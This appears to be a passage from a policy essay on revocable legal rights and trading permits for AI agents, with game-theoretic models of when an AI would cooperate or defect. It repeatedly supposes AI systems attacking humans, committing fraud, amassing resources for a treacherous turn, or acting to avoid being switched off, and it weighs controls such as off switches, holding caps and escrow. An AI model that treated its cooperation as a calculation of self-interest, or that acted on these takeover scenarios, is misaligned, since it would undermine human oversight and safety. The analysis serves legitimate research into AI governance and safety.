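Salib and Goldstein don't find this very worrying. If humans ever needed to move against AI systems, they argue, it would probably be because some of the systems had done something terrifying, such as trying and failing to take control permanently. People would then agree that sharing the world with AI was unsafe, and legal rights would not stop them from acting. When people commit terrible violence, the usual danger is that the public becomes too willing to ignore the perpetrators' rights. Salib and Goldstein also think overriding AI rights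 would be less serious morally, because the rights would exist to keep humans safe.

After a disaster like Fukushima, a government could probably find the political support to withdraw a valuable entitlement. Germany reversed its nuclear policy within months of the accident, and the long argument over compensation did not keep the power stations open. The law would not be much of an obstacle either, because agencies can suspend licences immediately in an emergency.

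### When the harm is gradual

The reply is much weaker if no such event happens. Suppose that, ten years after the first permits, 50,000 AI agents are trading. They pay 400,000 people to do deliveries, repairs and other physical work. Small wholesalers have been closing a little faster each year, and agents now own much of the warehouse space near the main ports. Some economists blame the agents for the closures, while others blame high interest rates or ordinary software that companies own. None of the agents has broken a condition of its permit.

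An agency could not revoke these permits for breach, so the legislature would have to repeal the scheme. The table compares how repeal might go in this case and after an attack.

| What makes repeal hard | After a frightening attack | When harm is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Investments in AI agents have probably collapsed already, so repeal adds little to the loss | Prices are still high, so repeal itself causes the loss |
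| Organised supporters | Few people want to defend the agents in public | Workers, customers and lenders have years to organise |
| Dependent businesses | Many accept disruption because they are afraid | They see a certain loss and a disputed benefit |
| Veto points | Legislators fear blame for delay | One chamber can wait for better evidence |

Salib and Goldstein would ban AI systems from buying political influence, which could stop the agents from lobbying for themselves. The ban would not stop 400,000 workers from writing to their representatives, which they would have good reason to do. Owners of the closed wholesalers would be harder to organise, because many would have moved on to other work and some would not be sure why their businesses had closed.

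Salib and Goldstein also describe a gradual danger. An AI system of moderate power receives rights and trades peacefully because it would lose too much in a fight. It uses its earnings to become more powerful until it no longer needs human trade and has little to fear from attacking. In this scenario, the frightening event comes at the end, when humans have no chance of winning and it is too late for them to unite.

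Salib and Goldstein have two answers to this. The first is to attach duties to AI rights. An agency could enforce these against one agent at a time, without a repeal. But if many agents grew richer and more influential without breaching these duties, the public would have to agree on stricter rules before it had seen any harm. The second is to strengthen human defences, for example with an off switch that works only some of the time, or a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Either would give an AI system a reason not to attack, even if legislators were still arguing about its rights.

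The farm buyouts are some evidence that a government can end an entitlement without a disaster. But peanut and tobacco quotas were losing value, so their owners had reason to accept a buyout while it was available. AI permits might become more valuable every year as the technology improved, which would give their supporters more reason to resist giving them up.

Compensation could still help. Paying each of the 400,000 workers $20,000 would cost $8 billion, less than the tobacco buyout. Paying the agents would be harder, because an agent that lost its legal capacity could not own the payment. If an agent kept enough capacity to own money, the government would be giving resources to the systems whose growing power it was worried about.

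### Could a ban be just as hard to undo?

Denying rights to AI systems might also be hard to reverse. AI Frontiers argues that state bans on AI personhood are premature because laws can be difficult to undo. If AI systems later turned out to be conscious, or if legal status proved useful for controlling them, a state might be stuck with the wrong rule.

AI Frontiers gives no examples of bans that lasted too long, and most of the mechanisms in this section apply only weakly to state bans on AI personhood. AI systems had no rights in these states before the bans, so the bans have changed little so far. Nobody has bought a licence that depends on them. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood, which leaves the decision to legislators. A supporter of AI rights in Tennessee would now have to persuade both chambers and probably the governor, whereas before the ban a court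 case might have been enough.

Conviction could keep a ban in place even if nobody had money at stake. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, has invoked the doctrine that God made only humans in his image, and has said that AI systems will never be sentient. New evidence about AI consciousness might not change his mind, and a legislature could not offer compensation in return for his agreement, as New South Wales did with taxi owners.

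Companies that own AI systems would have money at stake with or without a ban. Investors who buy shares in such a company are paying for the future earnings of systems the company owns outright. If a later law let those systems keep some of their earnings, the shares would lose value, and the investors would have the same complaint as someone who bought a taxi licence just before the rules changed.

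AI Frontiers would prefer governments to try narrow kinds of AI legal status on a small scale, then adjust or abandon them as they learn. That assumes a trial would be easier to abandon than a ban would be to repeal. Repealing Idaho's ban would not cause any lender to lose its security or any worker to lose an employer. Ending a trial that had attracted lenders and created jobs would be harder because it could do both.

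## Does revocability defeat the purpose of granting the entitlement?

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have rights so that these systems have something to lose by attacking people. If a government can withdraw the rights easily, they may be a weaker deterrent, because an AI that expects to lose them next year anyway has less reason to behave well now.

Revocability need not defeat the purpose, but it can. Much depends on what triggers a withdrawal and what the AI keeps afterwards.

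*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe its maker will keep it. It also warns that commitments can leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high. A staged entitlement has to address both concerns, because the government wants AI systems to believe its promise but also wants to be able to withdraw it if it turns out to be a mistake.

### Why an AI might not believe a bare promise

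Salib and Goldstein first consider a minimal set of rights, under which humans may not delete an AI or change its goals but still decide what it works on. In their model without any rights, each side gets 1,000 if both attack, while a side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Under the minimal rights, an obedient AI gets 1,500 and the humans it works for get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

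This result depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose a lone attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it from fighting, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then rather leave the AI alone, in which case it does best by attacking. No version of the minimal rights produces peace in this case.

Even with convenient numbers, the AI has to believe that the rights will last, although humans would benefit from revoking them. Humans might have made the promise only to gain time. If the AI expects a betrayal, it does best by attacking first, and humans who foresee this should attack too.

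The problem gets worse if AI systems are becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the "Thucydides Trap", in which a strong country attacks a rising rival before the rival can catch up. A staged scheme seems especially likely to make AI systems suspect such a move, since a government keeps the power to withdraw rights partly so that it can act before they become too strong.

### Why trade is easier to believe

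A contract in which humans and AI systems agreed not to fight would not help, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and then make another such deal.

The promise to keep trading is also more believable because humans would lose by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens often have secure contract and property rights without being able to vote. Few governments tax them so heavily that those rights become worthless, since doing so would destroy the trade that made the rights useful.

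In the larger version of Salib and Goldstein's model, each round of trade earns each side 3, so 1,667 rounds earn more than the 5,000 from a lone attack. They leave out discounting (counting later gains for less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount per round is tiny. If each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 60 to each side.

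A risk of revocation has the same effect. With no other discounting, a 1 per cent chance that trade will end after each round limits the expected total to 300. The chance would have to be below about 1 in 1,667 for trade to be worth more than attacking. A chance that low might be realistic if a round is a single sale and an AI makes hundreds a day, but not if a round is a year.

Salib and Goldstein also treat humans as a single player. A country might gain from trading with AI agents while the wholesalers those agents put out of business lobbied to repeal the agents' rights. An AI that followed politics would have to consider whether the winners or the losers were likely to prevail.

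### Early rights as a costly signal

Trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it, because each side still has to trust the other not to attack first. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

Salib and Goldstein think that humans could reduce the uncertainty by granting rights before AI systems are dangerous. Humans could still make the systems work entirely for human goals at that point, so sharing the proceeds would cost them something, and people who were only pretending to want peace would be less likely to do it. In a footnote, they add that trade might be more profitable for humans than control even at this early stage. The grant would then cost humans nothing, but it would still show that they benefit from cooperating.

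The grant is a weaker signal if humans can recover its cost later. If the government ends the example permit and gives the agent's $2 million to its developer, humans will have given up very little, and a government that planned this from the start could have made the same grant as an honest one. If the agent keeps the money, the grant has a real cost even if the permit lasts only 18 months.

A short grant can still be a costly signal if the AI keeps what it earned. The government could also strengthen the signal over time by leaving permits in place when revoking them would be popular.

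### What limits on government did for English debt

North and Weingast (1989) argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* that governments benefit from limits on their own power. A king will struggle to borrow if lenders know he can refuse to repay. Charles II of England refused in 1672, when he stopped payments to the bankers who had lent to the Crown.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, William and Mary replaced James II, and Parliament gained much more control over taxes and spending. Judges gained tenure during good behaviour, so the Crown could no longer dismiss them at will. North and Weingast argue that the new institutions let the government commit credibly to upholding property rights, and that its later borrowing shows how well this worked. *1689: Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created*, a LessWrong essay, summarises their figures: the national debt rose from £1 million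 in 1688 to £78 million in 1750, while the interest rate on government bonds fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1739.

Historians disagree about how much changed in 1688. Cox (2012) notes that several scholars have found no sharp break in property protection and many other things at the Revolution, although he and others found changes in areas such as access to credit. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, argues that English property was already fairly secure centuries earlier, and gives more weight to financial reforms that Britain needed to pay for its wars.

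This criticism matters less for AI permits than for the history of capitalism. A legislature could still make its promise more believable by limiting its own power to revoke. But the 14 per cent rate came five years after the Revolution, which suggests lenders wanted to see how the new government behaved before they trusted it. AI systems might likewise judge a government more by how it treats the first permits than by what the statute says.

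English lenders also had allies in Parliament, but AI agents would have no votes and would have to depend on the people who trade with them, such as lenders, customers and workers. These people can make an AI scheme politically hard to end, which also makes the government's promise easier to believe.

### How much revocation risk is too much?

A small model shows how the risk of revocation affects an AI's choice. It is a made-up illustration, and its numbers are not estimates.

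Suppose an AI gains c from trade in each period. It discounts the future by a factor δ, so a gain next period is worth δ times the same gain now. After each period, the government revokes the AI's permit with probability p. If it does, the AI receives K in the next period and nothing after that. K might be compensation or savings the AI is allowed to keep.

The value of cooperating, V, is the gain from this period plus the discounted value of what comes next:

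V = c + δ(pK + (1 − p)V)

Solving for V gives:

V = (c + δpK) / (1 − δ(1 − p))

Now let c be 10 and δ be 0.95. The AI could instead defect for a one-time gain of 150, for example by stealing from its customers and disappearing.

| Chance of revocation each period | What the AI receives on revocation | Value of cooperating | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 200 | Cooperate |
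| 2% | 0 | About 145 | Defect |
| 2% | 50 | About 159 | Cooperate |
| 10% | 50 | About 102 | Defect |

With a 2 per cent chance of revocation, any payment above about 18 makes cooperation the better choice, but the payment has to be about 124 if the chance is 10 per cent. Protecting what an AI has earned can therefore make up for a small risk of revocation, but it becomes expensive if revocation is likely.

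The model assumes that the risk stays the same, that the AI is risk-neutral, and that it uses each period's gain straight away. An AI that saved its earnings would lose more if the government seized them. The model also fixes the gain from defecting at 150, although a more capable AI could probably gain more. If defection were worth 250, even a permanent permit would not be enough to deter it.

### Would an AI respond to these incentives?

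The model assumes that an AI weighs future gains and acts on the result. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, doubts that training would give AI systems anything like the human sense of honour. The model does not require honour, because the AI cooperates out of self-interest, but the AI will therefore stop cooperating when it gains more by doing something else.

In the comments on Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain far more by breaking an agreement than by keeping it. Nardo replied that the proposal was for AI systems that could not yet seize a decisive advantage. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers the harder case of an AI too strong for anyone to enforce a contract against it. The legal form of a permit would matter very little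 to such an AI.

The p in the formula is the AI's own estimate of the risk, which may be much higher than the true figure. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that humans have a lot of control over what an AI sees and believes, so it may have trouble telling a real offer from a fake one. Developers also routinely lie to AI systems when they test them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests that companies set out in advance when they intend to be honest.

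The example agent would be in a better position than an AI in a laboratory because it could read the statute, check its bank balance and see what happened to other agents whose permits ended. Nardo makes a similar point about AI systems that work freely on the internet, arguing that so much evidence would be hard to fake. But another commenter on Nardo's post pointed out that AI systems with this freedom are also harder to monitor.

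### When revocation helps

In the first calculation, revocation does not depend on how the AI behaves. If the government instead revokes permits only for misconduct, and never by mistake, an AI that behaves well faces no risk of losing its permit, and the threat of revocation gives it a reason to cooperate.

Suppose the same AI could gain 28 from a single fraud, with a 20 per cent chance that the government would catch it and revoke its permit. If the permit is otherwise secure, its future value is 190, the full 200 less this period's 10. The AI's expected loss from the fraud is 20 per cent of that, or 38, which is more than the 28 it would gain.

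If there is also a 2 per cent chance each period that the government revokes the permit for some other reason, without compensation, the future of the permit is worth only about 135. The expected loss then falls to 27, which makes the fraud profitable. A government that revokes permits from well-behaved agents makes its own penalties less effective, because each agent has less to lose.

### Property rules and liability rules

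Legislatures can protect a permit to different degrees. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sets out three categories of protection that lawyers still use. Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent if they pay a price set by an outside body, such as a court. If an entitlement is inalienable, its holder may not sell it.

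Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the difference between property rules and liability rules with an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres, which has 1,000 owners. A nearby town would pay up to $10 million to turn it into a park, and each owner values their own parcel at $8,000. The sale would benefit everyone, but some owners may hold out for more than $10,000 each, and the town may then give up. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land at a set price, but that price may be too low for an owner who is attached to the place.

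A government that had to buy back 1,000 AI permits by agreement would have the same trouble with holdouts. It would also be bargaining with the systems it wanted to restrain.

The table compares four ways to write a permit, using the numbers from the illustration. It assumes the government keeps to the terms, which a later legislature might not do.

| Design | Protection against the government | Value of cooperating | Main weakness |
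|---|---|---|---|
| Permission at will | None | About 145, with a 2% chance of revocation and no payment | Good behaviour does not make the permit secure |
| Revocation for cause | A property rule until someone proves a breach | 200, or about 183 if officials wrongly revoke 0.5% of permits each period | The government cannot end a scheme that fails without any breach |
| Fixed term of 28 periods | A property rule until the term ends | About 152 at the start, but only 80 with ten periods left | The AI has less and less to lose |
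| Revocation at a set price of 200 | A liability rule | 200, however likely revocation is | The price may be wrong, or more than the government will pay |

The first two designs differ most in what the AI can control. An agent with a for-cause permit can protect itself by following the permit's conditions, and a hearing reduces the risk of losing the permit through someone else's mistake.

A fixed-term permit appeals to a cautious legislature because it ends by itself. But it gives an AI a reason to behave well early on and defect later. Salib and Goldstein say that their peaceful outcome depends on trade having no predetermined end. A legislature could reduce the problem by renewing the permits of AIs that had behaved well, but AIs and investors would then come to expect renewal, which would again make withdrawal somewhat harder.

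A set price for revocation lets the government end a permit without giving the AI reason to fear it. If the price equals what the permit would have been worth, the AI is indifferent to whether the government revokes it. Having to pay also discourages the government from revoking permits casually. For the example permit, the price might be the $900,000 the agent would have earned in the remaining 18 months. Ending 5,000 such permits would cost $4.5 billion.

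Setting compensation for a revoked permit would be harder than valuing a house. An agent may want its permit mainly because trade helps it pursue some other goal, and the permit's value for that goal has no market price. The government could use a formula based on past profits, but an agent that valued its permit at more than the payment would still have reason to resist revocation. If the formula were too generous, an agent might try to get its permit revoked.

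*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than any of these designs, arguing that a highly capable AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that these rights should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. People would extend the rights gradually, as each side proved trustworthy. If an AI believed that people would honour these rights, fear of being switched off would no longer give it a reason to attack. But if a government trusted the wrong AI, it could not lawfully take back the computers that AI ran on.

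### Licensing the capacity and protecting the holdings

Calabresi and Melamed observe that most entitlements are mixed. The law may let a homeowner refuse to sell to a neighbour and still let the government take the house for a fair price. An AI permit could also combine several kinds of protection:

- The power to make new contracts would be a licence. An agency could revoke it for a proven breach, and Congress could end it for any reason after a notice period.
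- The agent's holdings would be protected property. The government could not keep them just because the licence had ended.
- A receiver would carry out the supervised wind-down described earlier and pass what was left to a trust that the agent had chosen.

If Congress ended the example permit this way, the agent would lose its future earnings but could still count on what it had already earned. In the illustration, this is the difference between cooperation worth 145 and cooperation worth 159.

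The protection would also help the agent do business before the permit ended. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it prosecuted. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants could not recover their money, and became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchants. A bank might similarly be reluctant to lend to AI agents if their assets could be seized without warning.

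The trust's value to the agent depends on what the agent wants. If its goal is to map the sea floor, the trust could pay for surveys after the agent had lost its capacity. If it mainly wants to keep running, the money may be of little use unless the trust can pay to keep it running.

Protection should not extend to holdings an agent forfeits by breaking the rules. Suppose the fraud is again worth 28, with a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, a 2 per cent chance of revocation for other reasons and a payment of 50. If the agent loses the payment when it is caught, its expected loss from fraud is just under 30, so it does better by staying honest. If it keeps the payment whatever it does, the expected loss falls to about 20, and it does better by committing the fraud.

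### What if a dangerous AI keeps its money?

The main objection to the mixed form is that an AI could use protected money to fund the gradual rise in power described earlier, until it no longer needs peace. It could then stop cooperating, which researchers call a treacherous turn. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers this objection to its own proposal for A-corps, corporation-like entities for AI agents. An AI with an A-corp could collect resources it might not otherwise easily get, and turn on people sooner.

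*How to Count AIs* replies that the law can confiscate a misaligned A-corp's assets and dissolve it. Without A-corps, misaligned AI systems would still want resources and would look for them in less visible ways. A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop rogue AI systems.

Confiscation works if the AI misbehaves while it is still weak enough to stop. It is much less useful against a treacherous turn, in which the AI breaks no rule until it is too strong to stop. Forfeiture for a proven breach has the same gap, so it needs to be paired with some safeguard that applies before a breach is proved.

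A cap on holdings is the simplest safeguard. The example permit already limits the agent to $5 million, which is too little to fund much of an army. But 1,000 agents could hold $5 billion between them, and if they were copies of one model they might pursue the same goal. The cap would have to apply to the combined holdings of agents that share a model or act together.

Restrictions on spending could also help. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* distinguishes how freely an AI can spend a payment from how much long-term influence the payment gives it. Payments that are high in both seem the most likely to help an AI take over. The trust could therefore refuse to buy weapons, political influence or computing power for training AI systems, but still pay for sea-floor surveys.

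Escrow would delay the payment, with a third party holding the money until agreed conditions were met. One commenter on Nardo's post suggested this partly because a person meant to pass the money to an AI might be tempted to keep it. Another, Raemon, thought nobody should pay until society could reliably detect AI systems doing catastrophic things. Nardo agreed that AI systems should not control large resources before then, but was open to small, harmless payments earlier to set a precedent, such as a $100 donation to a charity the AI chose.

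Delay makes the promise less valuable. In the illustration with a 2 per cent chance of revocation, an escrow payment of 50 still makes cooperation the better choice if it arrives up to 19 periods after revocation. If the AI sees only an even chance of ever receiving the payment, the longest workable delay falls to five periods. Raemon's condition has no date, so a sceptical AI might give the promise very little weight.

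The government could shorten the delay for agents it had monitored closely, and set a final date by which it must either pay or prove a breach. If an emergency arose before then, it could freeze the money while it investigated. If it found nothing, it would have to release the money with interest, and other agents would probably watch whether it did.
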